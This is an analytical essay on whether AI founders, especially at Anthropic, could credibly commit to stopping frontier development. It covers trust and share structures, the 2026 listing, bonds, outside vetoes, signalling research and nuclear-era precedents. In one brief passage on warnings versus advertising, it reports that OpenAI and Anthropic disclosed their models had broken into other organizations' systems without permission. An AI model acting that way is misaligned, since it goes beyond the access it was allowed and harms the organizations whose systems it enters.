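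A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, which drew on Anthropic's public statements and an account by lawyers, criticized the fact that outsiders did not know how large that majority had to be. The lawyers' account, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), presents the trust's special shares as Anthropic's main innovation on the public benefit corporation, and describes the stockholders' power to override the trustees as a failsafe. After reading the 2026 filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

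If that is right, the structure protects a founder who wants to stop much more than it constrains one who doesn't. Investors who object to a stop by Amodei and his co-founders can't outvote the founders' share or replace the directors the trust chose. If the trustees want a stop and the founders refuse, the trustees' directors can dismiss Amodei, but the founders can appeal to the employees, as Altman in effect did in 2023. The trust then prevails only if a good part of the staff sides with five trustees against the people who hired them.

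The founders could also lose control by disagreeing. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote their share, it is voted in the same proportions as the public's shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A decision to abandon the frontier could split them, and public investors would then decide the general votes, though not who fills the trust's seats.

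The founders lose their share if fewer than three of the seven remain at the company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust's influence will grow as founders leave. The current trustees are the head of a global health charity, a national security expert, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, and one seat is empty. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They may still judge evidence of danger well, though they will depend on Anthropic's staff to explain it.

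Outsiders have little power to enforce any of this. The company and certain large, long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust agreement, according to the lawyers' account. Delaware law also lets stockholders, but not members of the public, sue if directors fail to balance profit against the public benefit. Stockholders need 2% of the shares in a private company, but in a listed one $2 million worth is enough, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offering price. A small group of worried investors could therefore sue after the listing. They would probably lose, because directors meet the duty if they make an informed, disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. The same lenient standard would protect directors who chose to stop.

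### An owner's subsidiary and a lab without products

DeepMind's founders sought independence after selling the company. Google bought the London lab in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board, whose members it never named publicly. The founders negotiated for years for a separate legal structure, partly because they thought no single corporation should control powerful AI. The talks ended without one in 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that May. Google planned for a board made up mostly of its own senior executives to review the lab's work, and in 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI group.

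Google owned the shares and paid for the lab's losses, so it had no reason to give control away. The founders could have resigned, but Google would have kept the technology and most of the staff. They had the most bargaining power before the sale, when they could have made irrevocable independence a condition of selling. Hassabis, one of the founders, may favour a joint pause, but Google would have to agree.

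Safe Superintelligence tried to avoid commercial pressure by having nothing to sell. Ilya Sutskever, one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman, founded it with two others in 2024. They announced that it would build only one product, a safe superintelligence, and that its business model left safety "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

The company can operate without customers, but it still needs investors. It raised about $3 billion in its first year, the last part at a valuation of $32 billion. Those investors will be paid only if the company eventually produces something valuable, so the model mostly delays commercial pressure rather than removing it. The founders did not publish any arrangement that would let an outsider halt the work. In 2025 Meta tried to buy the company, then hired its chief executive and co-founder, Daniel Gross. Sutskever took over and kept the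 company independent. That November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he might reconsider the plan to release nothing before superintelligence, partly because people need to see powerful AI in order to understand it. His reason may be good, but nobody outside the company had a say in whether to keep the plan.

Stopping would be easier for a lab like this than for Anthropic, because it has no customers to let down and far fewer chips to pay for. But stopping would also remove less capacity from the race.

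### What investors, lenders and suppliers can do

Selling shares does not by itself take away a founder's right to stop, but investors can attach conditions to their money. When the Japanese company SoftBank agreed in 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, it kept the right to cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. This gave SoftBank leverage over the nonprofit's directors without a seat on their board. The directors could still refuse the restructuring, but OpenAI would then risk losing $20 billion of the investment.

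Anthropic's founders kept more control as they raised money. They created their special share to help insulate themselves from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Google and Amazon, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power, hold mainly non-voting shares. They can still pressure the company as suppliers, because Anthropic owes them money whether or not it trains another model.

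Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offering price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026). The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering had closed, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each. Going by the terms Anthropic (2026) had announced two days earlier, existing holders sold only about 24 million of those shares, so the company received roughly $92 billion before fees.

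OpenAI filed confidentially for its own listing in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). Altman told staff that week to expect it "within the next year", according to The News International's *OpenAI files for IPO, eyes debut within next year; report* (2026).

The listing gave Anthropic enough cash to survive a fairly long pause. It already had $131 billion, by Mowshowitz's account, so it would now have around $223 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which implies costs of about $15 billion. At that rate it could go without revenue for more than three and a half years.

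*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, nearly twice the company's cash. Spread evenly over an arbitrary eight years, its total commitments of roughly $800 billion would cost $100 billion a year and use up the cash in a little over two years. Anthropic can therefore afford a pause of several months, but a permanent exit would require new terms from its suppliers or a business that still brought in a great deal of money.

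Lenders have a stronger claim than shareholders. Loan agreements often let them demand early repayment if a borrower breaks agreed conditions, which may include staying in its main line of business. A company that cannot pay may end up in bankruptcy, where a court seeks the best price for its assets. A founder who meant to close the lab would then see its models and contracts sold to the highest bidder, quite possibly a competitor.

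A stock-market listing would also let rivals hear of a stop sooner, because a listed company has to tell investors about a decision as important as abandoning the frontier. Executives who were secretly planning a stop could not legally sell their shares before announcing it. Staff, however, can gradually sell their shares and move the money into other assets once any restrictions on selling end. Those who have already done so have less reason to revolt than OpenAI's employees did in 2023.

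Public shareholders bought Anthropic stock knowing that they could not control the company. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that its public-benefit status might lead some investors to discount the stock, but the shares sold for more than the expected $70 to $78. That price does not show whether buyers believed the founders would ever stop. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar, told the Associated Press that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly" (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

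### A bond the founder would lose

Founders could use stronger devices than these, such as a forfeitable bond. A founder would hand money or shares to an independent trustee and lose them if the company continued past a stated danger sign.

In the earlier two-stage example, the founder gets 8 from continuing and 6 from stopping if the rival has held back, and 4 from continuing and 0 from stopping if the rival has raced. A bond worth 3 lowers the payoffs from continuing to 5 and 1, so the founder will now stop if the rival held back and continue if it raced. A strong conscience had the same effect, but the rival could not see it as it can see a bond. Because the rival now expects 6 from holding back and 4 from racing, it holds back. The founder then stops and keeps the bond, and both sides get 6.

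If a stop would halve the value of a $1.5 trillion company, the company would need to post a bond of more than $750 billion, forfeited if it continued, and it could not set aside that much. But the founders make the decision, and a bond on their personal wealth could work. Each of Anthropic's co-founders owns about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. Each has pledged to give away 80%, which leaves about $4 billion. If a stop halved the share price, each founder would lose about $2 billion of that. A founder who stood to lose all $4 billion by continuing would be financially better off stopping.

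Founders who care more about influence than wealth might pay the penalty and continue. A bond also needs someone to decide whether the danger sign has appeared, and that person would come under intense pressure with billions of dollars at stake. The forfeited money should go to someone with no part in that decision, because otherwise the recipient would profit from finding danger. American courts often refuse to enforce contract penalties that greatly exceed the harm done, so lawyers would have to set up the bond as a trust or a conditional gift. Bonds work better for smaller promises. For example, a company could post $1 billion as a guarantee that it will wait 60 days before each release, which would work if breaking the promise would earn it less than $1 billion.

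### Giving someone outside a veto

A founder could give an outside body the right to block a training run. Embedded evaluators of the kind Anthropic has accepted would already have much of the information needed to use that right, but their current role only lets them report what they find.

Governments already hold such rights over some companies. When Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the American government received a "golden share", a single share with special powers, including a say over closing plants. A government that saw a frontier lab as a military asset might use a golden share to keep it running, which would make an exit harder. An independent scientific body would be less likely to do that, but it would need money, expert staff and protection from lawsuits, and slow decisions would delay the company. Its members might also become reluctant to use a veto on uncertain evidence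 when it would destroy hundreds of billions of dollars in value.

### Contracts and shares that allow for a stop

A lab could negotiate a clause that suspends its payments for computing power if an independent body confirms a danger sign. The supplier would charge for that risk. Suppose a contract costs $10 billion a year, the chance of a stop is 5% a year, and the supplier could rent the chips to someone else for 60% of the price. The supplier would lose $4 billion a year if the lab stopped, so its expected loss is 5% of that, or $200 million a year, and the clause might add about 2% to the bill.

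That looks like a low price for the freedom to stop, but the chips would probably go to a rival. If the clause required the supplier to leave them idle, the expected loss would rise to $500 million, or 5% of the bill. The price would also rise if several labs were likely to stop at once, because the supplier might then find no buyer for the chips. Unless an independent party confirmed the safety concern, a company with too many chips could use it to escape a bad contract.

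The role employees played in saving Altman's job suggests another device. A lab could set money aside to pay staff if it stopped, so that they wouldn't have to choose between their savings and their judgment of the danger. Paying 5,000 people $2 million each would take $10 billion, which is large but manageable for a company with Anthropic's cash. The payments would replace only part of what many employees would lose on paper. They would also do little to keep competitors from replacing the lab's work if employees took the money and joined them. California, where most of the big labs are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements not to work for competitors. The company could instead spread the payments over several years of safety research, which would reward people for staying.

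Such a fund also makes staff support for a stop less informative. Outsiders would take a petition more seriously from employees who stood to lose millions than from employees the fund would compensate.

### A duty in law

A legislature could require developers to stop when a defined event occurs and give a regulator the power to enforce this. A company could not change the requirement on its own, and its rivals in the same country would face it too, which removes the main excuse for continuing. Amodei has asked for a similar requirement for model releases, though not for training.

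The law would need to define the event. Anthropic tried to define automated AI research four times in 21 months, which suggests how quickly a definition can go out of date. A regulator could update it faster than a legislature, but companies would lobby the regulator too. Foreign developers would be outside its reach.

A founder who does not want to wait for a legislature could sign an enforceable agreement with a state, as OpenAI did with California. Under the agreement, an outside body could confirm whether a specified danger sign had appeared, and the attorney general could then seek a court order halting training. This would burden the company very little until the sign appeared. But an attorney general can agree to release a company from such an agreement, and might do so for an employer that paid a large share of the state's taxes.

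## What makes a warning or a departure believable

No leading AI founder has posted a bond or given outsiders a veto to back a promise to leave the race. So rivals, officials and staff have to judge founders by what they say and what they give up.

Observers learn little from cheap talk, such as an essay. A costly signal separates sincere founders from insincere ones if a sincere founder loses less by sending it (*c*ₛ) than being believed is worth (*B*), and an insincere founder loses more (*c*ᵢ), that is, if *c*ₛ < *B* < *c*ᵢ.

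Suppose a company would gain $1 billion from being believed, through easier hiring and friendlier regulators. Each month it delays a model costs it $300 million in sales. A sincere founder values each extra month of safety work at $100 million, so for that founder the delay costs a net $200 million a month.

| Length of delay | Cost to a sincere founder | Cost to an insincere founder | Who would delay in order to be believed |
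|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $400 million | $600 million | Both |
| 4 months | $800 million | $1.2 billion | Only the sincere founder |
| 6 months | $1.2 billion | $1.8 billion | Neither |

Any delay between three and a third months and five months would identify the sincere founder. If being believed were worth $3 billion, perhaps because an important law depended on it, the delay would have to last between 10 and 15 months. A small sacrifice is therefore less convincing the more a company stands to gain from looking responsible, such as just before it sells shares.

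Real acts rarely separate founders who would stop from those who wouldn't so clearly. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a founder would really stop. If 90% of founders who would stop publish grave warnings, and so do 80% of those who wouldn't, a warning raises the rival's estimate only to 53%. In the earlier example of a founder's hidden conscience, the rival held back only if its estimate was above 60%, so it would still race. Now suppose 50% of founders who would stop take some expensive step, but only 5% of the others do. Seeing that step raises the estimate from 50% to 91%, and not seeing it lowers the estimate to 34%.

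An act can prove that a founder fears AI without showing whether they intend to stop developing it. A founder can be afraid of AI and still plan never to stop, because rivals might be worse.

### Paying now or paying later

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguishes two ways state leaders convince other states that they are serious. Leaders sink costs when they do something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops. They tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they back down, for example by making a public threat that voters would punish them for abandoning.

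A sunk cost shows how much somebody cared when they incurred it, but it doesn't change what is best for them afterwards. A company that lost $1 billion by delaying one model has no more reason to delay the next. Founders can change their later incentives by tying their hands, which means making a promise that carries a penalty only if they break it. But somebody has to impose the penalty, and it must exceed what the founder would gain by breaking the promise.

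| Act | Cost paid now | Cost of going back on it |
|---|---|---|
| Essay warning of catastrophe | Very little | Some embarrassment |
| Published promise to pause | Very little | Public anger, which was too weak to save Anthropic's promise of 2023 |
| Delayed release or training run | Lost sales and a weaker position | None once the delay is over |
| Reversible pause of the kind Irving proposes | The same losses on a larger scale | Little, since the company said it might resume |
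| Closing the lab | Most of the company's value | Rebuilding the team and investors' trust |

Closing the lab is convincing because it does both, but a founder can't try it out first. A warning in a share prospectus is weaker evidence of what the founders believe than it looks. Investors can sue a company for omitting a danger but seldom have reason to sue it for exaggerating one, so a careful lawyer might list human extinction as a risk whatever the founders thought of that risk.

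*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies signalling theory to AI companies. A beneficence signal is anything observable that indicates whether a developer's technology and methods are good for society. Rosenstock argues that a statement of ethical principles isn't enough, because nobody can observe an intention, and that people should look for signals that are hard to fake. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it would be hard to catch, because a weak gazelle couldn't leap that high. Harmless frogs, by contrast, can copy the bright colours of poisonous ones. A signal that would otherwise be easy to fake can still be believable if sending it requires a sacrifice that honest senders can bear.

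Rosenstock also warns that signals become less reliable over time. Once people reward a measure, companies aim for it and may neglect what it stood for. If the public praises companies for delays, for example, a company whose model isn't ready can present an ordinary schedule slip as caution. A delay is a sacrifice only if it holds back something the company could otherwise have built or sold.

Rosenstock is sceptical about demanding commitments, because every company wants the credit for making one without having to keep it. The alternative is to study what companies reveal in ordinary business. For an AI lab, that might include how much computing power its safety teams get, or whether managers who delay a product still get promoted. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test this on real companies, but it draws on an earlier model in which costly apologies helped players cooperate only when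 they met repeatedly and some were willing to trust first. A founder leaves the frontier at most once, so rivals have to guess from smaller sacrifices whether the founder is sincere.

### Advertising, or a bid for rules

Some warnings may leave the company that issues them better off, because telling the public that a product could overpower humanity also tells customers that the product is powerful. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, notes that sceptics have read AI companies' warnings this way.

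Anthropic has given sceptics some grounds for doubt. In April 2026 it said that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding software flaws to release publicly. In June it called for the option of a coordinated slowdown, days after filing confidentially to sell shares. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down."

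The other suspicion is that companies want rules that would hurt their competitors. Suppose safety rules cost every developer $100 million a year. Anthropic could easily afford this, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would have to close. A large company could profit from such rules even if the danger were imaginary.

Outsiders can test both suspicions. A company that only wanted to advertise would boast about its model's power and keep quiet about its disobedience, but OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had got into other organizations' systems without permission. After Coxon resigned, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". These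 admissions are poor advertising for a company about to sell shares, although some buyers may have taken even the break-ins as proof of the models' power.

People with less to sell share the fear. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, Nolan notes. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced systems. The fear is evidently not just a marketing invention, but the survey can't show whether any particular chief executive holds it.

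Who would bear the burden of a rule is useful evidence about whether Anthropic supports it to hold back competitors. California's 2025 transparency law, which Anthropic supported, puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That makes it a poor tool for crushing start-ups, though it could still help a leader against close rivals. Anthropic's mixed letters on the stricter 2024 bill count somewhat against its sincerity, because a sincere company should accept rules that burden it substantially. Support for a rule that would hurt Anthropic more than OpenAI or Google would be much stronger evidence of sincerity.

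A founder can also be honestly afraid of AI and pleased that fear sells. When both motives favour warning, warnings can't show which motive is stronger, but choices in which safety costs money can.

### Continuing after a warning

A founder who condemns the race and stays in it looks like a hypocrite, and one might expect the public to punish that. Jordan, Sommers and colleagues tested why people dislike hypocrisy in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017). In the first of five studies, 619 people read about characters such as an athlete who might be doping or a student who might be cheating in an exam. They thought better of a character who condemned the behaviour, but only if they didn't know whether that character engaged in it. In the second study, condemning a wrong improved a character's reputation more than denying having done it.

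The third study compared people who did wrong after condemning it (hypocrites), after denying it (liars), or after saying nothing. Participants rated the hypocrites 32 on average, the liars 36 and the silent wrongdoers 45. In a smaller replication, 338 people also rated hypocrites and liars lower than silent wrongdoers, but there was no clear difference between hypocrites and liars.

In the fourth study in the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, some characters condemned a wrong but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves. Participants thought these "honest hypocrites" were no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. In the fifth study, admitting to a different but equally serious wrong didn't help.

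Founders who warn about AI resemble the honest hypocrites, since everybody knows that they build it. If the result carries over from cheating and doping to companies, the public will forgive them for continuing, so their warnings do little to constrain them. Founders who let people falsely believe they would stop should face a greater penalty. This fits the anger over Anthropic's scaling policy, where critics complained mainly that staff had described the promise as binding.

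### Reversing a promise

Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the penalty that voters impose on leaders who back down. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) measured this penalty with survey experiments. Participants read that one country had invaded another. In some versions, the American president stayed out from the beginning. In others, the president threatened to intervene and then did not. The United States stayed out in both cases, but approval was about 16 percentage points lower for the president who had made the empty threat. Tomz found audience costs under a wide range of conditions, and they were larger when the president had escalated further.

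A promise to pause AI development is a promise not to do something, so a later experiment fits it better. For *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues surveyed 2,226 Americans online in 2014. Some read about a president who promised to stay out of a war and then joined it. The researchers also varied whether the president cited new information as the reason for the change.

| What the president did | Approval | Difference from a president who kept their word |
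|---|---|---|
| Promised to stay out and did | 51% | – |
| Threatened force, then stayed out | 29% | −22 points |
| Threatened force, then stayed out, citing new information | 65% | +14 points |
| Threatened force and used it | 53% | – |
| Promised to stay out, then used force | 41% | −12 points |
| Promised to stay out, then used force, citing new information | 51% | −2 points, too small to distinguish from zero |

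An AI company that promises to pause and then carries on most resembles the president who promised to stay out and then went in. That president lost 12 points, but an explanation recovered nearly all of them. Anthropic offered an explanation when it rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026.

Historical evidence suggests that the penalty is even weaker outside surveys. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in international crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders usually made their threats vague enough to back out of. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched earlier statements, and no public that opposed a war punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat. Foreign autocrats also didn't notice the pressure that democratic leaders were supposed to be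 under.

The two findings are compatible. Survey respondents read about a plain contradiction and have nothing else to go on, while real leaders avoid plain contradictions. Leaders who would be punished severely for backing down may also never make the threat, in which case historians can't observe the punishment. Anthropic's present wording, that it "would strongly consider pausing", is as easy to back out of as the threats Snyder and Borghard describe. A Chinese developer has little reason to think that angry American safety researchers could hold Anthropic to a promise.

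### The reputational cost of stopping

A founder who stops also risks looking foolish. If rivals continue and nothing terrible happens, people will say the danger was imaginary. Even if the exit persuades everyone to stop and prevents a disaster, the founder won't be able to prove it would have happened. Customers who relied on the company will also be slow to trust the founder with another company.

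Levy and colleagues' results are more encouraging. The president who dropped a threat because of new information, with military experts agreeing, got more approval than one who had never made the threat. In a follow-up survey, either new intelligence or the experts' agreement was enough to reduce the penalty for backing down. A founder who published alarming test results and had outside scientists confirm them might win similar approval from the public. Investors would be harder to please, because they would lose money even if they accepted the evidence.

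### What people gave up when they resigned

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He was 75, had sold his company to Google a decade earlier, and gave his age as one of his reasons. He therefore gave up little by resigning. People listened because he had helped invent the technology and no longer worked for a company that sold it.

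Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, gave up much more money, as far as he knew at the time. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticize it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists reported the terms, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's earned shares, so he kept his. His refusal is still just as strong a signal, because he couldn't have counted on keeping the shares when he made it.

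When Coxon resigned in September 2026, Anthropic was hoping to list its shares within weeks at a value of nearly $2 trillion. Huamani reports that he denied his warning was a "marketing stunt" and that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Staff who leave before a listing normally keep the shares they have earned and lose the rest, so he may have given up a lot, though neither Huamani nor Nolan gives a figure. Hubinger and Marks risked less, since they agreed with him publicly but kept their jobs.

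Of the three departures, Kokotajlo's is the best evidence of sincerity. It shows that he believed OpenAI was dangerous, but other people still have to judge whether he was right. None of the three stopped the work they left, and neither did the physicist Joseph Rotblat when he left the atomic bomb project.

A founder who resigned could sacrifice a smaller share of their wealth than Kokotajlo was prepared to. Founders generally own their shares outright and would lose money only if the price fell. They would also give up power, which may matter more to them, but outsiders can't measure that loss. Closing the company would be a far more expensive signal than resigning.

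### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

Anthropic has faced consequences for one refusal as a company. It supplied Claude to the American military under terms that barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei's statement that day mentioned a threat to designate the company a supply-chain risk, so he knew at least part of what it risked by refusing.

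The government did more than exclude Claude from military systems. President Trump and Hegseth ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even outside military work (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Anthropic's suppliers Amazon and Google are defense contractors, so a lasting ban could have crippled the company.

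Hegseth used two laws, and the courts have ruled in opposite ways on them. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the first designation and the wider ban. In August the same court ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech. The judge described the government's evidence as "slim".

In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the second designation, though the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports. By then the department had ended its contracts with Anthropic, started removing Claude and barred contractors from using the company on the department's work, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as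 a Supply-Chain Risk*.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

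The disagreement between the courts affects how strongly Anthropic's warnings count as evidence. If the government punished the company for speaking, as the California court found, its public statements are more credible because making them harmed the company. On the appeals court's view, only the company's refusal led to harm.

The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic won't accept just any terms for money, because it could have avoided the dispute by accepting the department's wording. The publicity helped Claude reach the top of Apple's chart of free apps within days, but the company could hardly have relied on that while the government was threatening it.

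The refusal is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would leave the race. Its defense contract was worth up to $200 million, about 1% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If stopping halved Anthropic's value, as in the earlier example of a bond, it would cost 3,750 times that amount. The wider ban threatened far more than the contract, but Anthropic could fight the ban in court, whereas it would have no legal recourse if it lost its position by choosing to stop. The refusal also did not keep AI from the military. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within about a day and said it contained similar limits.

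The appeals ruling also suggests that a credible promise to stop could make a company less acceptable to the government. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once prevented it from doing what government users asked. An official who worries about a supplier that blocks some uses will worry more about one that might abandon the technology.

Anthropic's new scaling policy took effect without the old promise to pause on 24 February, the day Hegseth made his demand. The company gave up this limit on building models in the same week that it took a considerable risk to keep a limit on how customers could use them, though the two decisions may have been unrelated.

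## Scientists and states that stopped nuclear work

Anthropic lost a customer over its refusal but kept building AI. Some physicists and governments stopped their nuclear work, or tried to, and historians have since learned what their rivals were doing at the time.

### An agreement not to publish

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and feared it from the start. In a chain reaction, a neutron splits an atom, which releases more neutrons that split more atoms. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another. Senior British physicists thought his reaction was unworkable, which it was at the time, and they disliked secrecy on principle.

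The question became urgent in January 1939, when word reached New York that chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom. Szilard wanted Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work secret. Fermi first answered "Nuts!" because he thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it", as Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*.

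By mid-March the Columbia physicists had found that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Fermi believed in publishing but went along with the majority, and the group asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold its papers. Szilard and his friends then proposed a pact. Laboratories would submit papers as usual, to record who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a competing group in Washington agreed promptly. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that the pact would work but supported it.

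Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join the secrecy pact. It had already published its finding that fission releases neutrons, and on 7 April it submitted an estimate of how many. Joliot believed in open science, and his team needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power. The team also doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Fermi had written to Joliot in February and had not mentioned secrecy.

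Both sides also misjudged what others knew. The French thought laboratories everywhere were working on the problem, but Weart found that only Columbia was doing a similar experiment. They cited an American press report as proof that the secret was already public, though it described a different, harmless effect. George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia, decided to publish partly because Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois already knew the results, but Szilard himself had told that physicist under a pledge of secrecy.

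The French estimate, published on 22 April 1939, prompted scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, to alert their governments.

Szilard had wanted Columbia to withhold its results even if Joliot kept publishing. He argued that Joliot would have to stop too, because Columbia could read his results and he couldn't read theirs. This argument only works for secrecy, because a laboratory can keep its lead if it stops publishing but not if it stops working. An AI company would therefore give up far less by hiding its methods than by ending its research.

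A year later, self-censorship worked. In spring 1940 Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that a reactor could use graphite. He lost his temper when Szilard suggested hiding the result, but kept it secret when Pegram asked. German physicists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. In June Gregory Breit, a physicist with a post at the National Research Council, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American physicists published on the subject.

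Breit had several advantages over Szilard. German troops were overrunning France, so physicists who had opposed secrecy six months earlier now accepted it. Breit was also an established scientist and had the backing of an institution. He promised authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original dates, so they would not lose credit. Szilard had suggested going further and paying young physicists who gave up publishing. The editors could also check that people complied, because they saw every paper.

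The effect of the secrecy is hard to judge. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of research by an institute that studies AI risk, Szilard probably slowed the German project, but this may have mattered little because the project was far behind for other reasons. The physicists had agreed only to keep a secret, and work on the bomb continued in the United States, with Szilard pushing for more of it.

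### From fearing the bomb to urging it

On 2 August 1939, less than four months after Joliot's final refusal, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had drafted. The letter warned that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and urged the government to support the research. Szilard had wanted secrecy so that Germany would not get the bomb first, and when secrecy failed, he wanted the United States to move quickly for the same reason.

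Szilard even used the threat of publication to push the government to act. In February 1940, when the government was doing almost nothing, he sent *Physical Review* a paper on how a graphite reactor could work and asked the editor to delay publishing it. Through Einstein, he told the White House that the paper would appear unless the government acted. The government's uranium committee met again, and $6,000 for experiments arrived. MIRI doubts that this committee caused the later acceleration of the American programme, so Szilard may have had less influence than the fame of the letter suggests. Szilard had worked harder for restraint than any other physicist, but he went on to help build the first reactor.

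### When the German threat ended

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, also began work on the bomb because of Germany. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he explained that he thought Hitler could not use a bomb if the Allies could retaliate with their own. In early 1944 he joined the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, at its laboratory in Los Alamos. That March, by his account, he heard the project's military head, General Leslie Groves, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb programme. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

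Rotblat had to refute a security file that accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He instead said he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. That was true, but because he could not disclose his reason for leaving, his departure could not serve as a warning. Los Alamos tested the bomb less than seven months after he left.

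Most of what people know about Rotblat's motives comes from accounts he gave decades after he resigned. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, his biographer Brown (2025) calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than Rotblat's later account, though no less noble. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) also reports inconsistencies between his papers and his story. Rotblat stayed in nuclear physics at first. He returned to Liverpool, where his superior James Chadwick valued what he had learned at Los Alamos, and moved into medical physics only later. His decades of campaigning against nuclear weapons, for which he shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, are better evidence of his sincerity than his resignation is.

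Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined out of fear of Germany, but he seems to have been the only scientist to leave for reasons of conscience. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he published four decades later, gives the reasons he heard from those who stayed. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought the majority were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

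Scientists who had joined the Manhattan Project because of Germany came to see the war with Japan as a reason to continue before the German threat had fully ended, so they were never without one. A founder who builds AI because a careless rival might build it first could be in the same position. If that rival failed, another would probably have appeared by then, or the founder would have found a different reason to stay.

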